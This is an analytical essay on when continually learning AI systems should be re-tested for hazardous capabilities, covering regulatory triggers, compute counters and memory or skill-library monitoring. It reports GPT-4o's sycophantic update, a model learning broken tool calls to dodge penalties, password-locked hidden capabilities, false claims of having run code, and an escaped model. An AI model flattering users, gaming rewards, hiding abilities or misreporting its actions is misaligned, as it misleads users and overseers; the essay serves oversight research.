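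Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, requires a new full assessment before external deployment of a later model version if that version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes the gain could materially undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. To find out, Google examines various checkpoints after a post-training run, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size and origin. It may add lightweight versions of its hazard tests. This is a fairly complete procedure for quick screening of new weights, but it starts when a training run ends, so a new tool or a growing memory store might not trigger it.

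California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define how much modification is substantial, but large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide. Google's two-part test is one such explanation. OpenAI uses its governance framework for the same law, but its rule for updating reports covers only models subject to the EU Act. SB 53 also requires only disclosure, which is a weaker duty than rerunning a particular test.

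### Approving changes in advance

US regulators have faced a similar problem with medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer usually needs a new authorisation for a significant change, which is awkward for software that improves with more data. Since a 2022 change in the law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the planned modifications, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol and the results meet the agreed criteria.

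For example, the plan for a program that looks for tumours in scans might allow retraining on images from a new scanner, provided the new version still finds at least 90% of tumours in a fixed test set. If it finds 88%, the manufacturer can't release that version under the plan. The guidance also allows for automatic changes and changes that differ between hospitals, which makes it more relevant to continual learning than most AI safety policies.

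A plan for a coding agent might allow certain tools, up to 20 million tokens per task and monthly fine-tuning on accepted code, as long as the agent's score on a short cyber test stays within five tasks of its score at the last full assessment. Any change outside the list, or a score above that range, would require a full test. Most of the argument about which changes are material would then happen before the developer had a particular release it wanted to ship.

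But the comparison is limited because a medical device has a narrow intended use, and its tests mainly guard against worse performance at that use. A hazard plan has to detect better performance at tasks nobody intended, which a general-purpose model could gain from learning in another domain. The approval process also differs. Under the Code, developers already describe how they intend to develop a model over the next six months and how future versions may differ, which resembles the first part of an FDA plan. However, the European Commission did not include a step in which the AI Office approves those changes and their test criteria beforehand.

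### A routine update that passed its checks

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. Users soon found it excessively flattering. When one user wrote that they had stopped their medication and had a spiritual awakening, the model answered "I am so proud of you", according to The Future Society, citing CNN. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release.

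OpenAI knew the date of the change and had tested the new version before release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the automated tests had looked good and that users in a small live trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and OpenAI released it. The company later suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had contributed to the sycophancy. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

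This was a change in propensity. GPT-4o had become more agreeable, but nothing suggests that it had become better at anything dangerous, so a full hazardous capability test, had OpenAI run one, would probably have missed the problem. The change led to testing, as it should have, but the tests did not measure what had changed. The "friendlier prompt" in the earlier table therefore needs a behavioural test as well as a capability check, and evaluators need to test changes in combination even if each has passed separately.

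### Who decides, and what escapes the record

Nearly all these rules depend on the word "material" or a similar term, and the developer is the first to judge whether a change qualifies. A full test can delay a release, so the developer has an incentive to call a change minor. OpenAI refers unclear cases to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which at least makes someone responsible for the decision.

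Honest misjudgement may be just as common. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Decisions about retesting can fail in the same way. A developer that thinks a system is weak will classify more changes as harmless and collect less evidence that could disprove that belief.

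Outside review would help, particularly of changes that were not tested. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how OpenAI began hosting assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November 2026 to evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Assessors like these could randomly select some of the untested changes and run the full test on them. The sample would need to be fairly large, because even if 20 random checks found no missed capability gains, up to 14% of the untested changes could still have produced them, at 95% confidence.

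Small changes can also add up. Let $C_0$ be the capability at the last full test and $C_n$ the capability after $n$ updates, and suppose a developer runs a full test when a cheap check shows a rise greater than $\delta$. The choice of baseline matters a great deal:

$$C_n - C_{n-1} > \delta \qquad \text{or} \qquad C_n - C_0 > \delta$$

With the rule on the left, capability can rise by as much as $n\delta$ without a full test. Suppose $\delta$ is three tasks and each update adds 1.5. Ten updates would use up 15 tasks of a 20-task margin and never trigger a test. Ignoring measurement error, the rule on the right would trigger one at the third update. Google compares each new version with the last checkpoint that had a full assessment, which is the better baseline. The Code's exemption for safe models offers similar protection. The reference model must itself have had a full assessment or have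 been on the market before the Code's publication, so a developer can't build a long chain of models that are each "about as safe" as the one before.

The hardest case is a system that learns without anyone making a new decision. Suppose a developer switches on an agent's memory in March and tests it that week. By September the agent has written thousands of notes and several hundred scripts, but the change record has no entries after March. OpenAI's framework covers "new or updated" deployments, and this agent probably counts as neither. The European Commission formally covers this case, because it treats a material change in capability as grounds for updating the report whether or not anyone intended the change. But developers must finish the assessment before release only if the change is deliberate. Otherwise they have a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds,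 and they won't find those grounds in a change record.

Each new version of Cursor's Composer would be recorded, but versions arrive too fast for anyone to judge individually. For both systems, it is sensible to treat the decision to let them learn as the deliberate change, and to approve only a limited amount of learning before the next full test.

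## Counting updates and training compute

A developer that approves a limited amount of learning can measure it by keeping a running total of the system's training since its last full test, and retest when the total reaches a set limit. Unlike a fixed schedule, this brings the next test sooner when the system trains more. The total comes from the training logs, so tracking it takes almost no extra work, and the system can't lower it by underperforming on a test. However, it covers only changes to the weights, so it would stay at zero for an agent that learns by saving notes and scripts.

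Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) wrote *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They list what a regulator could measure when a company modifies a model: money spent, compute used, the amount and variety of data, the size of the update, and the number of parameters changed. These are all proxies for a change in the model's behaviour, and the researchers conclude that only experiments can show how well each one predicts that change.

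### What each counter measures

The crudest measure is the number of updates, meaning how many times the developer changes the weights. This number can rise quickly. Besides Composer, Cursor has an autocomplete model called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab and collect the data for the next training step. Without pauses, Cursor could release 4,400 to 5,800 versions a year, around three times Composer's maximum.

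A limit of 1,000 updates would therefore trigger a full test of Tab every two to three months and of Composer about every seven months. But an update has no fixed size. A developer could train on the same billion tokens in 1,000 updates of a million tokens each or in ten updates of 100 million.

Counting tokens or examples solves that problem but does not account for what they contain. Ten thousand near-identical log files count as much as ten thousand different exploits of similar length.

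Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For a model with $P$ parameters that trains on $D$ tokens, a common approximation is

$$C \approx 6PD$$

Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, $P$ should be the number of active parameters. Compute is useful for comparing models of different sizes, but $P$ is constant for a single deployed model, so counting compute gives the same information as counting tokens.

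Distance in weight space measures the result of training instead of the effort. If $\theta_0$ stands for the weights at the last full test and $\theta_n$ for the weights after $n$ updates, there are two natural distances:

$$\text{net distance} = \lVert \theta_n - \theta_0 \rVert, \qquad \text{path length} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \theta_i - \theta_{i-1} \rVert$$

Suppose a developer makes 1,000 updates, each of length 1. The path length is 1,000 regardless of the updates' directions. The net distance is also 1,000 if every update points the same way, but only about 32 if the directions are random and unrelated, so it is less affected by noise. Neither distance measures how the changes affect the model's outputs. For example, in some network designs, doubling the weights in one layer and halving those in the next leaves every output the same.

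### The European Commission's one-third rule

The EU already has a threshold based on training compute, but it determines who is legally responsible for a modified model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified model, with the duties that follow, only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used training compute "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model". The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the threshold as high and says that modifiers will meet it only in exceptional circumstances.

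Suppose a developer used this rule as a reassessment trigger for a model with 100 billion active parameters that trains on one billion tokens from its users every day. That training uses $6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{9} = 6 \times 10^{20}$ operations a day. If the original training run took $10^{26}$ operations, a third of it is $3.3 \times 10^{25}$, and the model would reach that after about 55,600 days, or 152 years.

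One billion tokens a day may be too low, since Jackson and colleagues collect billions in each Composer training cycle. Five billion tokens every five hours would make 24 billion a day, if the company trained on all of them. The table compares the two rates. Its second and third rows are the Commission's fallback limits, which apply when a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute. The limit is a third of $10^{25}$ if the original model is in the systemic-risk category, and a third of $10^{23}$ if it isn't.

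| Limit on training compute | One billion tokens a day | 24 billion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| A third of $10^{26}$ | 152 years | 6.3 years |
| A third of $10^{25}$ | 15 years | 7.6 months |
| A third of $10^{23}$ | 56 days | 2.3 days |

So a limit scaled to the original training could trigger a retest within a year for a mid-sized model with very heavy traffic. It would almost never do so for the largest models, which are the most likely to be near a capability threshold. A fourfold rise in raw compute would take even longer, nearly 1,400 years at the lower rate. Anthropic's former fourfold rule avoided this problem because it used effective compute, judged from test results.

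The Commission sensibly made the limit relative, since a fixed limit would treat large and small models unequally. Fine-tuning a large model takes more compute than fine-tuning a small one on the same data. For retesting, however, a relative limit allows models whose original training used more compute to learn more before anyone checks them.

The rule also doesn't apply to a developer's updates of its own model. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same open checkpoint as Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot (Chowdhry, 2026, *Cursor*), so Cursor is a modifier under the European Commission's guidelines. If Moonshot trained Kimi on live use, no amount of compute would make it a new model, because the Commission treats everything the original provider does after pre-training starts as part of one model's lifecycle. The provider of a systemic-risk model must assess its risks continuously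 throughout that lifecycle, but the guidelines don't specify an amount of training that requires a test.

The estimate also depends on which compute is counted. A developer that trains on private synthetic data should count the compute used to generate it, including any samples it threw away. It is unclear whether a model's answers to real users count as synthetic data. If they do, and a company trains on one answer in ten, each training token takes about 26 operations per parameter instead of six, and the 152 years fall to 35. But a developer that distils a stronger model into a weaker one doesn't have to count the compute that trained the stronger one. Distillation can add capability with little additional compute, so this exclusion leaves a serious gap in a retesting trigger.

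The Commission chose one third because it expects a modification of that size to produce a significant change. That may well be right, but smaller modifications could also produce significant changes. A retesting rule needs a guarantee that modifications below the limit have changed nothing important. In a Joint Research Centre study, Pacchiardi and colleagues consider such a guarantee for models that learn online. If someone could calculate the greatest behavioural change that a given amount of fine-tuning can cause, a provider could allow for it before release. The researchers know of no technique for this and doubt that one will appear soon.

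### Large gains from little training

The capability gained per unit of compute varies greatly. If training compute $C$ gives a benchmark score $f(C)$, and an improvement raises the score to $f(kC)$, Davidson and colleagues call $k$ the compute-equivalent gain. They found that $k$ was above 5 for most of the post-training improvements they surveyed and above 20 for some. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. A fine-tuning method that used 1% and had a gain of 5 would match the effect of $4C$ of extra training with $0.01C$, or 1/400 of the compute. It would also use only 3% of the Commission's one-third allowance. The 1/400 figure is an illustration and not a typical value, because many of the surveyed improvements were prompts or tools rather than training.

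A little extra training can greatly improve a model's performance, partly because the model may already have a skill that it doesn't normally show. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) examined this in small, controlled settings. Fine-tuning only slightly changed the capabilities learned in pre-training, and further fine-tuning could restore one that seemed lost.

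In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) trained language models to perform certain tasks well only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without it. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to recover it fully. Training on one locked skill could also unlock others, even some behind different passwords. This is a problem for any retesting trigger that counts updates or compute, because a small amount of harmless-looking training might restore a skill that does not appear in the training data.

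Later work found similar effects in models without artificial locks, which could be easier to break than natural ones. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) limited how many parameters could change during fine-tuning. Training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. In a model with ten billion parameters, 100 is one in 100 million, so the number of parameters changed is a very poor guide to the gain. The result is weaker evidence against using the net distance the parameters moved as a guide, since each of those few may have moved a long way.

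*Bits That Count*, a 2026 follow-up, extended the comparison to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level. In many cases, a single example was enough for the model to reach a large fraction of its maximum performance.

### Learning something new or unlocking it

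The measure behind that result is excess description length, which Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define for supervised learning. Before each training example, one records how badly the current model predicts the correct answer. This is the loss, $\ell$, in bits. After training, one measures the final model's average loss on new examples, $L_{\text{test}}$. Over $n$ examples,

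$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*) \right]$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the input and correct answer of example $i$, $\theta_{i-1}$ are the weights just before the model trains on it, and $\theta^*$ are the final weights. The sum is roughly the amount of information about the task that the model absorbed and can apply to new cases.

Suppose two models each train on 1,000 examples, and the loss of each falls from 2.4 bits to 1.0. The first model's loss falls steadily over the whole run, so it averages 0.7 bits above its final value, for a total excess of about 700 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily over the first ten examples and then stays at 1.0, for a total excess of about seven bits. Counting training tokens would not distinguish the two models. But the first probably had to learn the task, while the second could probably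 do most of it already and only needed training to bring out the behavior its trainers wanted.

If the last full test brought out everything the model could do, unlocking a skill during deployment doesn't raise capability above the measured level. The safety margin then shrinks only when the system learns something new, which takes more data. Donoway and colleagues expect the amount of information needed for new learning to be both larger and more predictable than for unlocking. Training volume is therefore a better trigger after a thorough test than after a weak one. After a weak test, a few examples may be enough to unlock a skill the test missed, which would mean the measured margin never existed.

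One way to make the test thorough is to fine-tune a copy of the system on the hazardous task itself. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* discusses this method only for what it calls stationary deployments. Greenblatt and Roger warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable without high-quality demonstrations, for instance when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people who would write them. This problem grows as models overtake experts. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, point to many cases where people drew new capabilities out of existing models, sometimes long after release.

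Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, based a test on the difference in learning speed. They train a model for 100 steps on blatant examples of a behaviour, letting only a random fraction of its trainable weights change, and compare the result with the same training on all of those weights. A behaviour the model already has should appear even under the restriction.

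One test of this used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that made it claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With only 5% of its weights free to change, the model reached 64% of the score it got with all weights free for the false claims about code, and 0% for the other two behaviours. The fraction has to be right, because the model learned none of the behaviours when too few weights could change and learned all three when every weight could.

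Kane and colleagues studied tendencies rather than hazardous skills, and did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. Still, a developer could try something similar during each full test. It could briefly train an isolated copy of the system in each hazardous field, record how quickly the score rises, and set a lower training limit wherever it rises fast.

### Which data make volume informative

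A billion tokens of spreadsheet work add as much to a total token count as a billion tokens of vulnerability research, but only the research is likely to improve cyber test results much. Average loss can also hide gains in a hazardous field. Suppose 0.1% of a coding assistant's work involves exploiting software flaws, and training lowers its loss on that work by one bit per example. Its average loss over all work falls by only 0.001 bits, which nobody would notice. Donoway and colleagues make the same point generally: a rule learned on a fraction $\pi$ of inputs contributes only $\pi$ times its benefit to the average. The remedy is to keep a separate token count and a separate set of test examples for each hazardous field.

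The reward signal determines what the system can learn from the data. In a simplified version of Tab's reward, the model receives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$, so the model learns to show nothing when $p$ is below 25%.

The results fit this. In September 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$, the number of accepted suggestions per request hardly changed. Tab seems to have become much better at withholding suggestions that users would reject. It may also have become better at programming, but these figures don't show it. A large volume of training had mainly changed the model's propensity to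 make suggestions.

Training can even reward a system for avoiding work. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. It found that the model had learned to make broken calls when it was likely to fail, because this avoided the penalty. Each of those training cycles would still have added to a compute counter. Rewarding code that passes its tests is more worrying, at least where the work includes security, because finding a working exploit is a similar kind of problem.

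Novelty matters because a model learns little from what it can already predict. A high loss is not enough to show novelty, since random noise is also hard to predict. Excess description length stays near zero in both cases, because the loss is low throughout on familiar material and doesn't fall on random labels, however much compute the developer uses. The measure needs adapting for systems like Cursor's, which learn from rewards instead of correct answers. It would also be low when a few examples produce a large gain, so a developer shouldn't use it as the only counter.

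### Weighting compute by domain

A better counter gives more weight to training that is more likely to raise a hazardous capability. For each field $d$, let $D_d$ be the number of tokens since the last full test, and $w_d$ the expected rise in the hazard score per token. The estimated gain is

$$G = \sum_d w_d D_d$$

For one model, tokens and compute are interchangeable here, because each token takes the same $6P$ operations.

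The weights have to come from experiments. The Joint Research Centre study by Pacchiardi and colleagues describes a suitable procedure for a given way of modifying a model: choose the quantities to count, vary them systematically across several models, measure how capabilities change, and set a limit only if the counts predict the change well enough. For a cyber trigger, a developer could train copies of its system on increasing amounts of data from each field and run a short cyber test on each copy.

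Suppose these experiments show that a billion tokens of ordinary code adds 0.1 tasks to the score on a 100-task cyber test, a billion tokens of general security work adds two, and a billion tokens of exploit development adds 50. The deployed system trains on a billion tokens a day, of which 2% is security work and 0.1% exploit development. Its estimated gain is

$$0.979 \times 0.1 + 0.02 \times 2 + 0.001 \times 50 \approx 0.19 \text{ tasks a day}$$

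With a margin of 20 tasks and a rule to retest when half of it is gone, the trigger fires after about 53 days. If a group of security researchers joins and exploit development rises to 1% of the data, the estimate rises to 0.64 tasks a day and the trigger fires after about 16 days. The total number of tokens is the same in both cases, so an ordinary token counter would not show the difference.

Ordinary code keeps a small weight in this example because skills can transfer between fields. The sum assumes that each billion tokens adds as much as the last, which is wrong when the first few examples produce most of the gain. Brief training in each hazardous field during the full test would reduce this error by including those early gains in the baseline. A classifier that labels exploit work as ordinary code would understate the effect of that work 500-fold. Where each customer has a separate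 adapter, each adapter needs its own counter.

The developer can correct the weights after every full test. If the counter predicted a gain of 10 tasks and the test shows a gain of 18, the weights were too low, or the system gained capability in some way the counter doesn't cover.

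## Watching the growth and content of memory stores and skill libraries

If an agent learns by saving notes and scripts instead of by further training, its developer has to watch what it saves to know when to retest it. The store's growth rate is the easiest thing to watch, but experiments on ordinary tasks suggest that it is a poor guide to ability, and that a few entries can matter more than thousands of others.

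### How saved notes and code make an agent more capable

Skill libraries go back to Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game Minecraft. Voyager wrote small programs for tasks such as making a tool, saved the ones that worked and reused them in harder tasks, all without any change to its underlying language model.

Current systems run a similar cycle, often with text instead of code. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, describe one that works like this:

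1. The agent attempts a task, such as finding an order on a shopping site, and keeps a record of its actions.
2. A language model judges from the record whether the attempt succeeded. It has no answer key.
3. The system turns the record into a few short lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself, and stores them. Failures produce lessons too.
4. When a new task arrives, the system retrieves the lessons from the most similar past tasks and adds them to the agent's instructions.
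5. The agent reuses whatever seems to apply, and the record of the new attempt goes through the same steps.

On WebArena, a set of realistic web tasks, this raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) uses a related loop of generating, reflecting and curating. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also lets the curating procedure evolve, so the agent gets better at deciding what to save.

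Commercial agent skills, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025, are folders containing an instruction file and sometimes scripts, templates or reference material. The agent opens a skill when its description seems relevant to the task. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) counted about two million public skills in spring 2026, including some duplicates, up from 37,000 in January. An agent can therefore acquire skills that it did not learn from its own work.

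### A single program that solved a whole class of puzzles

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one answer is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, gave language models 100 of these puzzles in sequence and let them keep a written memory. For puzzle $x_i$, the best version of the system works in two steps:

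$$M_i = \text{Cur}(M_{i-1}, x_i, R_i), \qquad \tilde{y}_i = \text{Gen}(x_i, M_i)$$

$R_i$ contains the three most similar earlier puzzles and the model's answers to them. The curator, Cur, uses these to revise the old memory $M_{i-1}$, and the generator, Gen, then answers with the new memory as input. Both are the same model with different prompts, and neither has access to the correct answers.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
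|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 10% | 12% |
| Cheatsheet instructions with an empty memory | 19% | 10% |
| Similar past answers pasted in without curation | 6% | 11% |
| Curated memory with retrieval | 99% | 14% |

Early on, GPT-4o wrote a short Python program that tries every combination of numbers and operations. The curator saved the program, and GPT-4o mostly reused it from then on. Claude kept working by hand and never saved a general method, so it gained almost nothing from the same memory system and puzzles. A monitor that counted completed tasks would have missed this difference, because it would have recorded 100 for each model.

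The Game of 24 is an ideal case because one program solves every puzzle. On a set of engineering questions, the same method lowered GPT-4o's score from 53.2% to 51.2%. Some of the system's other gains came more from its instructions than from its memory. Claude's score on 133 problems from the AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, rose from 6.7% to 40.6%, but it reached 30.1% with an empty memory. To find out what an agent has learned, a developer should therefore compare it with the same agent using an empty store, not with the bare model.

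### Number and size of entries

Counting entries or their tokens takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to read them. But in the Game of 24, nearly all the useful growth in GPT-4o's memory was one short program, and everything the model saved afterwards could add at most a few points to its score.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, varied what agents stored and measured the effect. One agent answered questions about hospital records by writing code, and another planned routes for a self-driving car. Both mostly used GPT-4o mini and retrieved similar past cases as examples.

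| What the agent kept | Hospital entries | Hospital accuracy | Driving entries | Driving success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the initial examples | 100 | 16.9% | 180 | 40.5% |
| Every attempt | 2,411 | 13.0% | 2,125 | 32.5% |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 1,881 | 31.4% | 1,161 | 37.0% |
| Attempts that matched the known answer | 1,012 | 38.9% | 1,178 | 50.9% |

Both agents performed worst with the largest store. In the driving experiment, the last two stores were almost the same size, but the agent's success rates with them differed by 14 percentage points. A third agent, which classified network attacks, scored between 60.0% and 63.3% whether its store had 100 entries or 1,300.

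Xiong and colleagues found that when a new task resembles a stored case, agents tend to produce output very similar to that case. This helps when the stored case is correct, but agents copy mistakes just as readily and may then save the copies.

A deployed agent rarely has the answer key assumed in the last row, but in some hazardous fields the task itself provides one. An agent that tries to break into a practice machine usually finds out whether it succeeded, so it can select its memories strictly without human help. Memory might therefore be more effective in hacking than in work where success is a matter of opinion.

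Errors can also outlast the entry that caused them. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes an agent that follows a faulty rule, stores a record of the result, and later derives the same rule from that record. Deleting the original rule doesn't remove the record. The paper compares several designs after ten rounds of learning, on three sets of tasks with three models. Agents that kept only records of past attempts averaged 53.5%, while agents that kept both records and rules averaged 49.3%. The best design averaged 59.9%. It kept the records, wrote temporary guidance for a task when that seemed useful, and deleted the guidance afterwards.

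An agent that works out its rules from raw records each time it needs them can improve while its library of saved rules stays empty. A trigger that counts saved skills would miss this improvement, so the monitor would have to cover the raw records too.

A large store also makes it harder to find the right entry. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini chose the right skill more than 90% of the time from libraries of up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time from 200. Those models are old, and the size at which libraries stop helping varies. *Skill-Use* (2026) reports that most of the loss came as libraries grew from one skill to ten, mainly because models didn't open any skill, with little further change up to 30. In *CaSKG* (2026), which organises skills in a graph to improve retrieval, one model did best with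 500 skills and another with 1,000.

Poor retrieval can leave useful skills unused, a risk that counting entries would not reveal. *SkillAlign* (2026) tested one model on household tasks in a text-based simulation with a library of 1,000 skills. The model scored 47.9 when it saw every skill in full and 72.1 when it saw compressed versions. A similar improvement to a deployed agent could raise its score by 24 points without adding an entry, so changes to retrieval belong in the change record.

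### Skills that experts write and skills that agents write

If some entries matter far more than others, knowing where entries came from might help to identify the important ones. Li and colleagues tested this on 87 practical tasks with automatic checks, using 18 agents, each a combination of a model and the software that runs it. Each agent attempted the tasks with and without skills curated by experts for each task. These skills contained general methods for a type of problem, not the answer to the specific task. They raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

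Three of the combinations also attempted the tasks with skills they had written themselves. Their success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than without skills, whereas curated skills had raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Sometimes an agent never opened the skill it had written, or had used up effort writing the skill that it needed for the task. Other skills contained errors stated as fact.

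This is weaker evidence against learning from experience than it first appears, because the agents wrote their skills before attempting the task and had no results to learn from. ReasoningBank and Dynamic Cheatsheet, which base their entries on attempts, both produced gains. The size of the loss is also uncertain. *SoK* (2026) reports an average loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark, though the tasks and models have changed since.

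The gains from curated skills were very uneven, and success rates fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. On the ten tasks that benefited most, success rates rose by an average of 67 percentage points, which accounts for about 46% of the total gain across all 87. On one of those ten, which involved detecting intruders in a network, the success rate rose from zero to 81.5%.

Adding more skills didn't reliably produce larger gains. Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points, those with two or three gained 19.0, and those with four or more gained 10.1. Compact skills raised success by 19.0 points and the most exhaustive ones by 0.7. These comparisons involve different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the pattern.

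Of these results, the rise in success from 29.5% to 48.4% on seven cybersecurity tasks is the closest to a hazardous capability test. Seven tasks is a small sample, and at least some of them concern defence, but a 19-point rise on a 100-task cyber test would use up nearly all of a 20-task margin. A developer should probably run a quick check as soon as an expert-written security skill is imported, even if it is the only new entry that month.

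### Sharing between agents

A developer can log where each entry in a memory store or skill library came from and how many agents have a copy. These records matter because a discovery spreads much faster when agents share it than when each has to make it independently. If one agent in a thousand works out a useful attack technique and saves it privately, only that agent's test result is out of date, but if it saves the technique to a common library, the results for all thousand may be.

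Sharing can also give a weak model skills that it could not have written. In SkillsBench, the small model MiniMax M2.7 succeeded on 18.1% of tasks without skills and 34.9% with them, slightly more than the 32.7% that the stronger GLM 5.1 achieved without skills. A model that was well below a capability threshold when tested for release could be much closer to it after getting skills written by experts or a better model.

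Suzgun and colleagues had mixed results when they gave smaller models the memories of larger ones, since a weak model may misread or misapply good advice. The number of copies of an entry therefore measures how widely it has spread, not how much it improves an agent's ability. The count also misses skills that users rewrite or share outside the developer's platform. The most useful event to monitor is probably an entry's move from a private store to a shared one, because the developer can review the entry before other agents receive it.

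### New entries, code and reuse

A store can fill up with near copies, so a developer might count only new material. One way is to convert each entry into a vector $v$ that represents its meaning and compare it with everything already in the store $M$:

$$\text{novelty}(e) = 1 - \max_{e' \in M} \cos(v_e, v_{e'})$$

An entry that repeats an old one, such as another note about the same spreadsheet, scores near zero, while a note about an unfamiliar spreadsheet would score highly. An important correction can also score near zero. If an agent fixes one line of a failing script, the two versions have almost the same vector, although only the second works. Systems like Dynamic Cheatsheet, which revise one continuous memory, might not have separate entries to compare.

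The share of entries that contain executable code is more obviously relevant to hacking. Code can carry out a procedure exactly and with little computation, as the Game of 24 solver did. But the lessons in ReasoningBank are text, and they still raised success on WebArena by five to eight points. A capable model can also turn a written description into working code. Another problem is that the share falls when an agent adds many ordinary notes. If a store grows from 100 entries with 20 scripts to 1,000 with 50, the share drops from 20% to 5% while the number of scripts more than doubles. A count of working scripts would at least avoid this problem.

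Reuse seems a better signal than either, because an entry that never affects the agent's work can't explain an improvement in it. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined LEGO-Prover, a system that writes computer-checked mathematical proofs and stores lemmas (small proven results) for later use. Of the more than 20,000 lemmas it had stored, only 1,233 reached the model during the final attempts on problems it solved, and exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions.

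They also reran TroVE, which stores Python functions for mathematics questions, and found three successful reuses in 3,201 questions. It did better on three of the four subjects without access to its library. In a follow-up with newer models, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) found that LEGO-Prover's advantage over a simpler method disappeared once both had the same computing budget. A trigger based on library size would have fired repeatedly on LEGO-Prover, although its library seems to have improved its performance little or not at all.

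The system's logs show which entries it retrieved, but the agent may not have reused them. Searching the output for exact copies misses entries that the agent adapted, so the follow-up also measured how much each lemma's wording would have to change for it to appear in the proof. Even confirmed reuse doesn't always improve performance, as the copied errors in Xiong and colleagues' experiments show.

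For a hazard trigger, the more serious problem is that reuse depends on what users happen to ask for. An agent might save a working exploit while helping a security researcher and then spend six months processing invoices. The exploit's reuse count would be zero, but anyone who asked for it could still get it. Frequent, successful reuse is a good reason to examine an entry early, but unused entries need examining too.

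### Harmless entries in combination

Reviewing entries one at a time can miss what an agent could do by combining them. Suppose one skill reads files on a user's computer and another sends data over the internet. Each has ordinary uses, but an agent with both could send private files to a stranger.

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked for such combinations among 1,520 skills from the public registry ClawHub. They listed eight abilities, including reading files and using the network, and ten combinations that a cautious policy would forbid. The 651 skills that contained no forbidden combination on their own formed 211,575 pairs, and an automatic scan flagged 22.25% of those pairs.

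A human reviewer, helped by two language models, checked a sample of 200 and found that only about 18% of flagged combinations were actually risky, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 27%. Under a further assumption, this implies that about 4% of all the pairs, or roughly 8,600, are risky.

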